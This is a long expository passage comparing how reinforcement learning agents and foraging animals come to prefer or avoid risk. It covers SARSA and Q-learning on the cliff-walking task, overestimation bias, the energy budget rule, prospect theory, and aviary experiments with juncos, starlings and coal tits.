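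Other agents each faced four tasks, some favoring the safer option and some the riskier one. Their learning rate for bad surprises evolved to between 0.13 and 0.32 on average, below their learning rate for good surprises. By the formula above, such agents should overvalue gambles. But when both options had the same positive average, the largest group of agents chose the safer one almost every time.

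The hot stove effect can explain this. An agent with a low learning rate for bad surprises needs several bad results before it gives up on a gamble, so it is less likely to abandon a good one, though some agents still do. Homma and Takezawa also found that agents with a single evolved learning rate did about as well and had similar risk attitudes. Learning slowly enough may therefore matter more than treating good and bad surprises differently.

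When both options lost points on average, more agents chose the riskier one. James March had found a similar pattern in simulated learners in 1996. The starting estimates probably contribute to this pattern in Homma and Takezawa's simulation. Every estimate starts at zero, so if the results are mostly gains, the first option that yields a gain looks better than one the agent hasn't tried, and the agent may never try the other. If the results are mostly losses, whatever the agent tries soon looks worse than the alternative. The agent then switches back and forth, which gives its estimate of the gamble more chances to recover from bad luck. Starting estimates that are too high act like the bonus for rarely tried options, but their influence fades with experience.

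### Allowing for its own random moves

Exploration can also make an agent cautious, because a random move near a hazard may bring a large penalty. The standard example is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The episode continues after a fall, so termination can't explain any caution the agent learns.

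The shortest route runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. The route along the far side of the grid takes 17. Two closely related algorithms learn different routes because they have different learning targets:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the value of the best next action)
- SARSA uses r + γ × (the value of the next action that the agent actually takes)

Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards, so it learns the edge route. SARSA's target includes the agent's random moves. With 10% exploration and four directions, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each of the ten squares beside it. Falls therefore reduce the reward by about 10 × 0.025 × 100 = 25 points per crossing, while the far route takes only 4 extra moves, so SARSA learns to stay away from the edge.

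During training, SARSA earns more reward than Q-learning, which keeps falling off the cliff. SARSA's caution is consistent with being risk-neutral in return, because exploration does cause falls. The caution becomes a mistake if the designer switches off exploration after training and keeps the learned route, because the agent then loses 4 points per crossing to avoid falls that can no longer happen.

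More training at the same exploration rate doesn't change SARSA's route, but less exploration does. By the same rough count, the edge becomes the best route once exploration falls below about 1%. If the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero while learning continues, both algorithms end up taking the route along the edge. This is the opposite of the hot stove effect, where less exploration makes the agent more cautious.

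Randomness in the task has a similar effect on the route, but the designer can't switch it off. Delétang and colleagues trained agents to reach a reward near water, where wind pushed them in a random direction on half their steps. The risk-neutral agent earned the highest average return by taking a middle path, neither right beside the water nor as far from it as possible.

### Overestimating uncertain options

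Q-learning has a bias that can look like a preference for risk. Its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often high partly by luck. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At least one is too high three quarters of the time, so the higher estimate averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 1. The agent therefore overvalues any state that offers many actions with uncertain results.

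Another example in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how this affects behaviour. The agent can end the episode at once with a reward of 0, or move to a second state that offers many actions. Each of these gives an average reward of −0.1, but the rewards vary widely. Early in training, a Q-learning agent usually moves to the second state, because at least one of the actions there has given high rewards so far. The agent is choosing the option with the higher estimated average, although an observer might think it was accepting a lower average for the chance of a large reward.

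This error tends to correct itself, unlike the one behind the hot stove effect. The agent goes where its estimates are too high, collects more results there and finds them worse than expected. The bias fades with data if the learning rate shrinks so that each estimate averages more and more results. If the learning rate is constant, recent luck continues to affect the estimates and some of the bias remains. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience can't collect the new results that would correct the bias.

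Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates built from different experience. The agent uses one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value, so an action that looks good by luck in the first set has no automatic advantage in the second. Some later algorithms use the lower of two estimates instead. In the example with errors of 1 in either direction, the lower of two estimates for the same action averages −0.5. This can make an agent avoid actions whose value it is unsure of, even though its objective is still the average return.

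The two kinds of selection can therefore bias the same agent in opposite directions. Taking the highest estimate makes the agent overvalue entering a state whose actions have uncertain outcomes, while giving up on a gamble after bad luck makes it undervalue that gamble.

### Neural networks trained to be risk-neutral

Large neural networks combine several of these effects, so the cause of a risk attitude is hard to trace. Delétang and colleagues tested agents trained by meta-training, in which a network with memory practises on many short tasks until it can learn a new one from its results. In each task, the agent chose twenty times between an arm with a fixed payoff and one with a variable payoff. The payoffs changed from task to task, so the agent had to learn them each time.

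Of five agents with different built-in risk settings, one should have been risk-neutral, but by the twentieth choice it was slightly risk-averse. It tended to choose the fixed arm even in some tasks where the variable arm had a somewhat higher average. The researchers believe that random exploration during training caused this, but they didn't test the idea.

Biased sampling is another possible cause. The test compared the agent's choices with the true averages, which the agent had to estimate from at most twenty results. Even an agent that used its twenty choices as well as possible would sometimes abandon the variable arm after bad luck and have no good reason to return. A fair test would therefore compare the agent with the best possible learner rather than with an agent that knew the averages from the start.

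Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) ruled out this explanation in one experiment in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* by showing the agents the odds. Each agent saw the contents of two urns, chose one and received the reward for a marble drawn from it. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, white 0 and red −1. In the tests, one urn held ten white marbles and the other held ten marbles in any mixture of the three colors. The researchers averaged the choices of five trained agents over all 66 possible mixtures.

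With the neutral setting, the agents were close to risk-neutral, but not fully. They had nothing to discover within a task, so bad luck with earlier draws can't explain the difference from risk neutrality. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest noise in the training updates or the overestimation described above as possible causes, but leave the question open.

The researchers gave the other agents in the study their risk attitudes by changing the agents' luck during training. For each outcome, the simulator drew several candidates and then favored either those the agent valued highly or those it valued poorly. Good luck made agents risk-seeking, and bad luck made them risk-averse. For the coin flip that pays 0 or 2, bad luck that cut the chance of winning to one in three would lower the flip's learned value to 0.67, the same value an agent would learn if its learning rate were twice as high for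 bad surprises as for good ones. More training of this kind doesn't correct the attitude, because every new result comes from the same distorted odds. A simulator that is accidentally too harsh or too generous could produce the same effect.

A preference for the safe option can also be a way of gathering information. In another version of the experiment, the agents couldn't see the urns and made twenty choices from the same pair. The neutral agents always began with the urn whose marbles were all the same color. One draw revealed everything about that urn, so from the second choice onwards they could compare the other urn with a known value.

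## When an animal should gamble for food

The simulated bees bred by Niv and colleagues avoided variable flowers as a side effect of learning quickly. Since about 1980, behavioural ecologists have developed risk-sensitive foraging theory to find the conditions in which a preference for steady or variable food itself helps an animal survive and breed. In the simplest models, the animal already knows the odds of each food source and has nothing to learn, and the theorist works out which choice serves it best.

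The best choice is the one with the highest reproductive value. *Clarifying the relationship between prospect theory and risk-sensitive foraging theory* (Houston, Fawcett and colleagues, 2014) defines this, for simple cases, as the number of offspring an animal can expect to produce over the rest of its life, given its current state. It plays the same role as value in reinforcement learning, with offspring in place of reward. Biologists can in principle calculate reproductive value from an animal's chances of surviving and breeding, without watching it choose, whereas economists infer people's utility from their choices.

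A small bird in winter can't breed until spring, so its reproductive value depends on surviving until then. The best-known model covers a single night.

### The energy budget rule

Small birds can't feed in the dark, and one that reaches dusk with too little energy in reserve starves before morning. In 1981 David Stephens compared two food sources with the same average gain, one more variable than the other. He assumed that the bird picks one in the morning and stays with it until dusk. Many small random gains add up to a total that roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If m is the bird's expected reserves at dusk, c is the level it needs and s is the standard deviation of its reserves at dusk, then

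chance of survival = Φ((m − c)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point z standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose the bird needs 40 units. Its reserves at dusk have a standard deviation of 5 on the steady source and 15 on the variable one:

| Expected reserves at dusk | Survival on steady source | Survival on variable source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.01% | 9% |
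| 35 | 16% | 37% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 84% | 63% |
| 60 | over 99.99% | 91% |
| 80 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

If the bird's expected reserves are 45, they exceed the threshold by 5. This surplus is one standard deviation on the steady source but only a third of one on the variable source, so bad luck is more likely to erase it on the variable source. If expected reserves are 35, the bird is 5 short of the threshold, and good luck is more likely to cover the shortfall on the variable source. Under the resulting energy budget rule, the bird should choose the steady source if its expected reserves exceed the threshold and the variable source if they fall short.

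When the averages differ, the bird should choose the source with the higher (m − c)/s, even if that source provides less food on average. A bird that expects 35 on the steady source does better on a variable source that would leave it with 30 on average, because its chance of survival rises from 16% to 25%. A bird that expects 45 on the steady source should refuse a variable source that would leave it with 50 on average, because its chance of survival would drop from 84% to 75%. In this example, the bird should give up as much as 10 units of expected reserves to get variability or to avoid it.

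The choice hardly matters when the animal is far from the threshold. At 80, the two sources differ by less than half a percentage point. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) argues that natural selection would then put little pressure on an animal to follow the rule. It is therefore weak evidence against the theory if an animal ignores the rule when it is very well fed or almost certain to starve. The argument is sound for this model, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers rarely know how far an animal is from its threshold. Experiments have given the rule only mixed support.

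### Switching sources during the day

A real bird can change its choice of food source during the day. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara analysed this version in 1982 and found that the rule still holds if the bird applies it continuously. At each moment, the bird adds the average gain it can expect in the time left to its current reserves, then takes the steady source if the total is above the threshold and the variable source if it is below.

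The freedom to switch is worth a lot. McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, a review of the theory, give the chance of survival for a bird that starts the day expecting to reach the threshold exactly. If it has to commit to one source, it survives half the time. If it can switch, and the standard deviations are s₁ on the steady source and s₂ on the variable one, its chance is

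s₂/(s₁ + s₂)

With standard deviations of 5 and 15, this is 75%. The bird's prospects vary three times as much below the threshold as above it, so it tends to rise above the threshold quickly and take longer to fall back below it.

The value of a given amount of energy also depends on the time of day. At dusk it is a step: a bird with 39 units dies, one with 41 lives, and one with 60 is no better off than one with 41. Earlier in the day, a bird that is behind may still catch up, and a bird that is ahead may fall back. For a bird that follows the switching rule, the chances are:

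| Time left until dusk | Expected reserves of 35 | Expected reserves of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 55% | 92% |
| A quarter of the day | 38% | 99% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

Before dusk, the value of energy follows an S-shaped curve. The curve is convex below the threshold and concave above it, so the bird should gamble when its energy is below the threshold and play safe when it is above. As dusk approaches, the curve gets steeper until it becomes a step at the threshold.

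Lim and colleagues objected that the usual economic measure of risk aversion, the curvature of the value curve divided by its slope, is undefined when that curve is a step. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, reply that the measure applies because the bird makes its choices before dusk, while the curve is still smooth.

McNamara and Houston also describe a forager that meets two types of prey, one of which yields more energy for the time it takes to eat. To maximise its average intake, the forager would sometimes have to ignore the poorer type. But when its expected reserves are above the threshold, it should eat both types, because a steadier supply of food improves its chance of surviving the night even though the average is lower. When they are below the threshold, it should eat only the better type, which raises both the average and the variability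 of its intake.

### When low reserves don't justify a gamble

Under the energy budget rule, the bird gambles because it expects to miss a deadline. People often shorten the rule to "gamble when hungry", which leaves out the deadline. A hungry animal that can keep feeding and gains energy on average does better to play safe.

Suppose an animal gains one unit of energy with probability p in each time step, loses one with probability q, and otherwise stays the same. It starves if its reserves ever reach zero. If p is greater than q and there is no limit on reserves, its chance of ever starving from reserves of x is (q/p)^x. Compare two sources that both gain 0.1 units per step on average:

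- on the steady source, p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, so q/p = 0.5
- on the variable source, p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, so q/p = 0.8

The steady source is better however hungry the animal is. With reserves of 3, the animal has a 12.5% chance of starving on the steady source and a 51% chance on the variable one. With reserves of 1, the chances are 50% and 80%.

A small bird's situation lies between these two models. It has a deadline every evening, but it also has to survive the days that follow, so a surplus at dusk is useful as a reserve for the next morning. McNamara and Houston find the best behaviour by backward induction from the end of winter, the same method used for the coin game. Houston and Rosenström describe the value of energy at dusk, with many days to go, as a curve rather than a step. The curve keeps rising above the threshold but gradually flattens, which gives the bird a reason to be careful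 even when it has enough energy to survive the night.

If the bird gains energy on average during the day, it should gamble only near dusk and only when its reserves are low, which is a wedge-shaped region on a plot of reserves against time. Earlier in the day, it should play safe at any level of reserves, because it has time to recover. But if its reserves near dusk are so low that it could starve within minutes, it should play safe and eat whatever it finds.

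Interruptions to feeding can create a similar pattern without nightfall. In a 1985 model by Barnard and colleagues, snow or a predator could stop a shrew from feeding for a while. With very low reserves, the shrew's main danger was starving immediately, so it did best to choose the steady food source. With somewhat more, its main danger was an interruption it couldn't outlast, so it did best to gamble on reaching a safer level. With high reserves, it did best to choose the steady source again.

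Gambling becomes more useful when an animal loses energy on average at every food source. In one calculation by McNamara and Houston, animals could store at most 20 units of energy and lost an average of 0.02 units per step at both a steady source and a variable one. Animals confined to the steady source died at a rate of about 28 per 10,000 steps, and those confined to the variable source at about 38. The rate was about 15 for animals that could switch between the sources according to their reserves.

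In better conditions, an animal gains little from knowing when to gamble. When a bird gained energy over a full day and night, always taking the steady source led to only slightly more deaths than the best policy, while always taking the variable source led to many more. Gambling at the right moment can make a large difference to a bird near starvation at dusk, but a bird that forages well is rarely in that position. McNamara and Houston conclude that natural selection favors caution much more strongly than gambling. So even if the theory is correct, evolution may not have produced animals that reliably gamble when they should.

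These results also count against the psychologist Sandeep Mishra's broader 2014 proposal that decision-makers should take risks whenever they are far from a desired state. Houston and Rosenström object that the best choice also depends on how much time the animal has, what happens if it fails and whether it can try again.

### Predators, disease and the chance to breed

Animals can also die from predators, disease or accidents. Ecologists call these deaths background mortality when they happen regardless of the animal's reserves. If both food sources carry the same background mortality and the animal needs food only to avoid starving, background mortality doesn't change which source is better. For example, if the bird with expected reserves of 45 also has a 10% chance of being eaten, its chance of survival falls from 84% to 76% with the steady source and from 63% to 57% with the other, so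 the steady source is still better.

The choice can change once food also allows the animal to breed. Suppose an animal in no danger of starving needs 2 more units of food to breed. A steady source provides 1 unit a day, and a variable source provides 2 or nothing with equal probability. Both take two days on average to provide enough food. If nothing else can kill the animal, it will breed either way. But if it has a 20% chance of being killed each day, its chance of breeding is 64% on the steady source and 67% on the variable one. If the daily risk is 50%, those chances fall to 25% and 33%. The variable source is better because it often lets the animal breed on the first day, and each extra day of waiting reduces its chance of surviving to breed by less than the previous day did.

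McNamara, Sami Merad and Houston analysed a fuller model in 1991. An animal starves if its reserves reach zero, and turns any food above an upper limit into offspring. McNamara and Houston's review compares the policy that produces the most offspring over a lifetime with the one that is best for long-term survival. In this table, "gain" and "loss" refer to the average change in energy while foraging:

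| What the animal needs food for | Gain, low reserves | Gain, high reserves | Loss, low reserves | Loss, high reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | steady | steady | may be variable | steady |
| Survival and breeding, no background mortality | steady | steady | variable | variable |
| Survival and breeding, with background mortality | steady | variable | variable | variable |

An animal that gains energy on average and faces no background mortality has no reason to hurry, because it can keep breeding indefinitely if it avoids starvation. Background mortality shortens its future and so acts like extra discounting, as a constant hazard does for a reinforcement learning agent. Under this mortality, the animal does better to gamble on breeding soon once its reserves make starvation unlikely. The higher the mortality, the lower the reserves at which it should start to gamble. An animal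 that loses energy on average should gamble at every level of reserves, because waiting takes it further from breeding and closer to starvation.

The same reasoning explains why an animal might prefer variable delays. Suppose a rival may take the food at any moment, and the chance that the food is still there after t seconds is e^(−0.1t). After a fixed wait of 10 seconds, the chance is 37%. If the wait is equally likely to be 5 or 15 seconds, the chance is 41%, although the average wait is the same.

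### Two thresholds and a moderate gamble

The energy budget rule always favors either the steadiest food source available or the most variable one. With two thresholds, the energy an animal needs to survive and the higher amount it needs to breed as well, a moderately variable source can be best. Andrew Hurly proposed such a model to explain why wild hummingbirds sometimes preferred flowers with a moderate amount of variation.

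Houston and Rosenström illustrate the model with a reproductive value of 5 for surviving and 7 for surviving and breeding now. Survival is worth more than immediate breeding because the animal can breed later. Suppose three sources all leave the animal with 45 units on average. One always leaves 45, a moderate one leaves 40 or 50, and an extreme one leaves 30 or 60, with equal probability in each case. The best source depends on what the animal needs:

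| Needed to survive | Needed to breed | Always 45 | 40 or 50 | 30 or 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42 | **7** | 6 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 5 | **6** | 3.5 |
| 44 | 54 | **5** | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 60 | 0 | 2.5 | **3.5** |

When the animal needs 40 to survive and 50 to breed, both sources give it an even chance of breeding. The moderate source always provides enough to survive, but with the extreme source the animal dies half the time.

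Cold weather raises both thresholds, because the animal burns more energy. If they rise from 40 and 50 to 44 and 54, the animal should switch from the moderate gamble to the steady source. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) points out that this is the opposite of what the single-threshold model predicts, since in that model colder weather can only push an animal towards gambling. If it gets colder still, both models predict that the animal should gamble, because it can't survive otherwise.

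The second threshold makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. An animal may gamble because it is short of food or because it has enough to try for a chance to breed, and colder weather can make it more or less willing to gamble. A researcher who knows neither threshold could explain almost any single preference after the fact. Houston and Rosenström suggest looking for more distinctive evidence, such as a preference for intermediate variability or two changes of preference as conditions improve.

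### Risk-averse in energy or in fitness?

The bird that expects 45 units and turns down a variable 50 gives up food but improves its chance of survival. Some researchers have called risk-sensitive foraging irrational because an animal that avoids variable food may get less food on average. Houston and Rosenström reply that this criticism confuses energy with reproductive value.

The word "risk" causes further confusion because it has two meanings, which Autzen (2023) distinguishes in *The two faces of risk*. In economics it usually means the spread of possible outcomes, while in everyday use it means the possibility of harm. When expected reserves are above the threshold, the steady source has both the smaller spread and the smaller chance of death. Below the threshold, the steady source still has the smaller spread but has the greater chance of death. The bird that expects 35 units reduces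 its chance of dying from 84% to 63% by choosing the source with more spread, so it is risk-seeking about energy but risk-averse about death.

In the breeding model, a well-fed animal that loses energy on average should choose the variable source in order to breed, even though the steady source would give it a better chance of avoiding starvation. By Autzen's definitions, this animal is risk-seeking in both senses.

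In all these models, however, the animal is risk-neutral in reproductive value, just as the can-collecting robot was risk-neutral in return. The animal's attitude to risk in energy comes from how energy affects its survival and number of offspring.

How extra energy translates into reproductive value depends on the environment as well as on the animal's body. One study measured how long honeybees survived without food after meals of different sizes and used the results as a utility function. Houston and Rosenström object that survival time is not the same as reproductive value. A worker bee contributes to the next generation mainly by helping its colony grow, and the benefit of extra energy depends on what food the bee can expect to find later.

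### Why the rule is not prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes a pattern in human choices that looks much like the energy budget rule. People tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. In one experiment, most people preferred a sure $240 to a one-in-four chance of $1,000, although the gamble was worth $250 on average. People also give more weight to losses than to gains. In another experiment, people would accept an even chance of winning or losing money only if they stood to win at least twice as much as they could lose.

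*On the evolutionary origin of prospect theory preferences* (McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov, 2008) argues for that origin using a foraging model. It treats the energy needed to survive the night as the reference point from which people measure gains and losses. An animal that expects to fall short faces a loss and should gamble, while one that expects a surplus faces a gain and should play safe.

Houston and colleagues reject this explanation. In prospect theory, value depends on changes from a reference point, usually a person's current position, while in the energy budget rule it depends only on the final level. Suppose two birds both expect to have 45 units at dusk, one after a lucky morning and the other after an unlucky one. Under the rule, they should make the same choice, whereas prospect theory allows their choices to differ because of their histories. The foraging curve could produce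 caution about gains and gambling over losses at every level of reserves only if its turning point moved whenever the animal's reserves changed, but the turning point stays at a fixed threshold.

The energy budget rule doesn't explain the extra weight of losses either. A bird that expects exactly 40 units and has to commit to one source for the day has a 50% chance of survival. Gaining 5 units first raises its best chance by 34 points to 84%, while losing 5 lowers it by only 13 points to 37%. The gain matters more than the loss, which is the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky found. For a bird that can switch sources during the day, small gains and losses at the threshold count about equally. The model McDermott and colleagues used has a symmetrical curve, so it also gives gains and losses equal weight at the threshold.

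A different foraging model does produce some of prospect theory's patterns. In *Risk Attitudes in a Changing Environment*, Mallpress, Fawcett and colleagues simulated an animal that starves at zero reserves and breeds at an upper threshold. Its reserves changed by −8, −2, +2 or +8 units per step, depending on conditions, plus some random variation. Conditions tended to persist, with a 5% chance per step of changing to each of the other three states. They then offered the animal a single gamble with the same average as its current gain or loss. In very good conditions, for example, it could swap a sure gain of 8 for a 27% chance of gaining 30.

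At intermediate reserves, the animal did best to refuse the gamble in very good conditions and accept it in very bad ones. In moderate conditions, where the chance of gaining or losing 30 was only about 7%, it instead did best to accept the gamble when gaining and refuse it when losing. People show the same fourfold pattern when they buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

The pattern depends on the current offer helping to predict future conditions. An animal in very good conditions can expect them to last, so it has little reason to gamble, while one in very bad conditions may starve before they improve. When Mallpress and colleagues made conditions change almost at random from one step to the next, the fourfold pattern disappeared. When they made conditions last so long that the animal usually bred many times or starved before any change, a single gamble made almost no difference to its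 reproductive success.

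## Tests on animals and the comparison with artificial agents

Researchers can test the energy budget rule in an aviary by checking whether a bird switches from steady to variable food when it can no longer expect to gather enough by dusk. The first experiments found this switch, but most later ones did not.

### The junco experiments

In 1980, Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam tested seven yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. One feeding station always offered the same number of seeds, and the number at the other varied from visit to visit. The five birds tested when they could expect enough food for the next 24 hours preferred the constant station, while the four tested when they could not preferred the variable one. Two birds were tested under both conditions, and both switched preference.

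Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, repeated the test with four birds of a related species. A junco in a 10°C aviary ate about 765 millet seeds over a ten-hour day to keep its weight constant. It ate 163 in the first hour and a half, so it needed another 602 by dusk. Caraco then removed the food for a few hours before supplying seeds at a controlled pace. In each test, the bird first made 24 visits with only one station open at a time, to learn what each offered, and then chose freely 25 times. Caraco counted 18 or more choices of one station as a preference.

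| Energy budget | Hours without food | Seeds per hour afterwards | Seeds by dusk at that pace | Tests | Preferred constant | Preferred variable | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 120 | 900 | 34 | 26 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 2 | 90 | 585 | 30 | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| Negative | 4 | 60 | 270 | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The birds switched in the predicted direction, but it's hard to see how this helped them survive. The variable station never gave more than twice the constant amount, so on the negative budget a bird that won every gamble would still have got only 540 seeds, short of the estimated survival threshold of 602. On the positive budget, a bird that always gambled on 0 or 6 seeds would have had far less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling short. The real threshold was probably lower, since birds carry some fat, and a hungry junco may have expected feeding to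 improve. Still, the preferences were strongest where the rule gives them little value, so the birds seem more likely to have followed a rule of thumb triggered by hunger than to have calculated the odds.

Slow feeding could also have caused the effect, because Caraco varied the pace of feeding along with the length of the fast. A later junco experiment, which Bateson calls the clearest demonstration of the effect, changed the temperature instead. The birds chose between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the constant option at 19°C, when three seeds per trial met their needs, and the variable option at 1°C, when three seeds were too few.

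### Starlings and coal tits

Starlings, unlike the juncos, preferred a fixed amount of food to a gamble with the same average, even when they were losing weight. In *Energy budgets and risk-sensitive foraging in starlings*, Abreu and Kacelnik (1999) let them choose between 5 units of food every time and a gamble that gave 2 units with probability two thirds and 11 with probability one third. The birds preferred the fixed option both when they got as much food per day as they would normally eat and when the experimenters rationed food so that they steadily lost weight, though never below 80% of normal. Because the experimenters controlled each bird's daily total, gambling may have offered little prospect of making up the shortfall, but the same could be said of the juncos, which did gamble.

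A starling weighs several times as much as the smallest songbirds and can survive longer without food, so a single bad day matters less to it. *Risk-Sensitive Foraging in Coal Tits* (Bautista, Martin and colleagues, 2001) therefore tested coal tits, which weigh 9 grams, using variable delays instead of variable amounts. One feeder delivered food after either 3 or 30 seconds, with equal probability. The other had a single delay, which software lengthened by 10% after a bird favored that feeder and shortened by 10% after the bird favored the variable one. The delay at which it settled is the certainty equivalent of the variable feeder. A bird indifferent to risk would settle at the average delay, 16.5 seconds.

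At 14°C, with limited food, the four birds lost weight and valued the gamble on 3 or 30 seconds as highly as a fixed wait of 8.5 seconds on average. This is much shorter than the gamble's average wait, so they were risk-seeking. At 24°C, with enough food, three of the four were still risk-seeking, though less so. The fourth settled at 29 seconds, so it was the only bird to switch fully from avoiding variability at 24°C to seeking it at 14°C.

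Bautista and colleagues interpret this as partial support for the rule. However, the pauses between trials lasted minutes, so a day of good or bad luck with the delays would have changed a bird's intake by less than one food reward. Cold and hunger changed the birds' preferences, but the survival benefit that the rule relies on was almost absent.

### The overall record

Kacelnik and Mouden reviewed the evidence in 2013. Houston and Rosenström report that only 10 of the 35 studies that varied both the amount of food and the energy budget found the predicted switch. The share of failures rose over time, even though journals are probably more willing to publish successes. Chance alone would rarely produce a full switch, so the ten successes are unlikely to all be flukes. But the rule held in fewer than a third of the studies, so it can't serve as a general description of how animals forage.

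Houston and Rosenström add that the failures count against the experimenters' predictions, which may leave out something about the conditions in which the animal evolved. Body size is one possible explanation, since the failures tend to involve larger species. But one earlier study of a chickadee weighing under 10 grams also found no effect of energy budget on its choices between amounts of food.

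Animals respond much more consistently to variable delays than to variable amounts. Bateson describes a 1996 review of 59 studies covering 28 species, in which animals almost always preferred a variable wait to a fixed one, and more often than not preferred a fixed amount to a variable one. *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995) reports an experiment on starlings that tested both. In one treatment, the birds chose between a fixed 5 units of food and a variable 3 or 7 units, always after 20 seconds. In another, they always received 5 units and chose between a fixed wait of 20 seconds and a variable wait of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. They chose the variable wait more often, although it averaged 31.5 seconds.

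The pattern for amounts has become less consistent since then. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which animals of eight species, including pigeons, rats, macaques and humans, preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to a fixed amount equal to the average. Preferences also vary within a species. Breeding Siberian jays preferred the variable option, while unrelated subordinates avoided it. Rhesus macaques took more risks in laboratory tests than when they foraged in a large enclosure. Gorillas and orangutans were risk-neutral when a reward might or might not be under a single cup, but risk-seeking when it was under one of several cups, even though the odds were the same.

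A species' habitat doesn't explain its risk preference well either. Some researchers argued that chimpanzees prefer variable food because food is uncertain in the wild, while others argued that lemurs avoid it because Madagascar's environment is unpredictable. Houston and Rosenström find neither argument convincing, because an animal can also cope with an unpredictable environment by hoarding food or using less energy.

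The order of an animal's choices provides another test of the rule. Suppose a bird needs 40 units at dusk, expects 38, and takes a gamble that adds or subtracts 5. If it wins, it expects 43 and should switch to the steady source. If it loses, it expects 33 and has more reason to gamble. A bird that applies the rule continuously therefore never leaves the variable source because of a loss. Rats, monkeys and people often do the opposite. They repeat a gamble after a good outcome and abandon it after a bad one, as a learner that remembers only its last result would. Researchers call this pattern win-stay, lose-shift.

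### Memory, perception and learning

Some explanations treat risk attitudes as a by-product of how animals remember and learn. The most developed is scalar utility theory, which assumes that errors in memory grow in proportion to the amount or delay remembered. An animal remembers an amount μ as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation γμ, where γ is a constant. To choose between two options, it draws one memory of each and picks the larger remembered amount or the shorter remembered delay.

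With γ = 0.4, an animal choosing between 5 units and an even chance of 3 or 7 would take the fixed option about 54% of the time. It remembers 7 less precisely than 3, so a remembered 7 exceeds a remembered 5 less reliably than a remembered 3 falls below it. For two equally likely outcomes, the certainty equivalent is their geometric mean, the square root of their product, whatever the value of γ. For 3 or 7 units this is 4.6, below the average of 5, so the theory predicts risk aversion. For delays of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds it is 12.3 seconds, so the variable wait is better than a fixed 20 seconds, as the starlings' choices suggest.

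A second explanation is that animals calculate a rate for each meal and then average the rates. If five units of food arrive after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds, the rates are 2 and 0.08 units per second, which average 1.04. Five units after a fixed 20 seconds is 0.25 units per second. An animal that compares these averages prefers the variable wait, even though that choice provides less food per second overall. This account also predicts some aversion to variable amounts, because larger meals usually take longer to eat.

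Both theories come close to predicting the delay at which the hungry coal tits settled, which was 8.5 seconds. The rate theory predicts 6.1 seconds and scalar utility theory predicts 9.5. But neither explains why the same birds settled at longer delays when they were warm and well fed.

Houston and Rosenström make several objections to scalar utility theory. It always predicts risk aversion when an animal chooses between a fixed amount and an option that gives one of two equally likely amounts with the same average, so the 15 studies that found the opposite contradict it. It also doesn't always predict a preference for variable delays: if the longer delay is more likely than the shorter one and memory is accurate enough, the theory predicts that the animal will avoid the variable option.

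The theory also predicts behaviour that is too random. Suppose an animal with perfect memory chooses between one option with a wait of 4 or 12 seconds and another with a wait of 5 or 15 seconds. Under the theory, it will pick the second option whenever it recalls the 12 and the 5, which is a quarter of the time. Pigeons in a similar experiment rarely chose the option with the longer average wait.

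Another argument starts from perception or learning. If a meal twice as large has less than twice the effect on an animal, then by Jensen's inequality a variable meal has a smaller average effect than a fixed meal of the same average size. Houston and Rosenström reply that the inequality is about averages, and animals don't necessarily average the effects of their meals. For example, an animal that gives more weight to recent meals will value an option highly if it gave 0 units of food many times and then 2 units many times, but will value it little if the order was reversed. The evolutionary theory doesn't have this problem, because natural selection depends on the average number of surviving offspring.

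Small samples also complicate these tests. An animal that visits a fair variable feeder 12 times has a 23% chance of seeing equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. Caraco avoided this problem by making each station supply the same total during training. Forced visits to both options, which animals in the wild don't have, also limit the hot stove effect, in which a learner gives up on a gamble after early bad luck.

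Lim and colleagues defend the energy budget rule by making it gradual. They measure the pressure to prefer one option as the difference in the chance of survival between a variable source and a constant one with the same average. This difference shrinks with distance from the threshold, so an animal's indifference far from the threshold is weak evidence against the rule. They also argue that evolutionary and memory-based explanations are compatible, because an animal's energy budget could determine the direction of its preference while its perception determines the strength.

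The gradual rule can explain weak preferences more easily than strong ones. It doesn't predict that the starlings would stay cautious while losing weight, unless their real threshold was much lower than the experimenters assumed. The juncos' behavior is also hard to explain with this rule, because they had clear preferences at budgets where the calculated survival benefit was close to zero.

### What carries over to artificial agents

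Foragers and reinforcement learning agents can face the same decision problem, but they differ in how they come to solve it:

| | Foraging animal | Reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory says it maximises | Reproductive value | Expected return, as the designer defines it |
| What an ending means | Death and no further offspring | A future value of zero after termination, but not after truncation |
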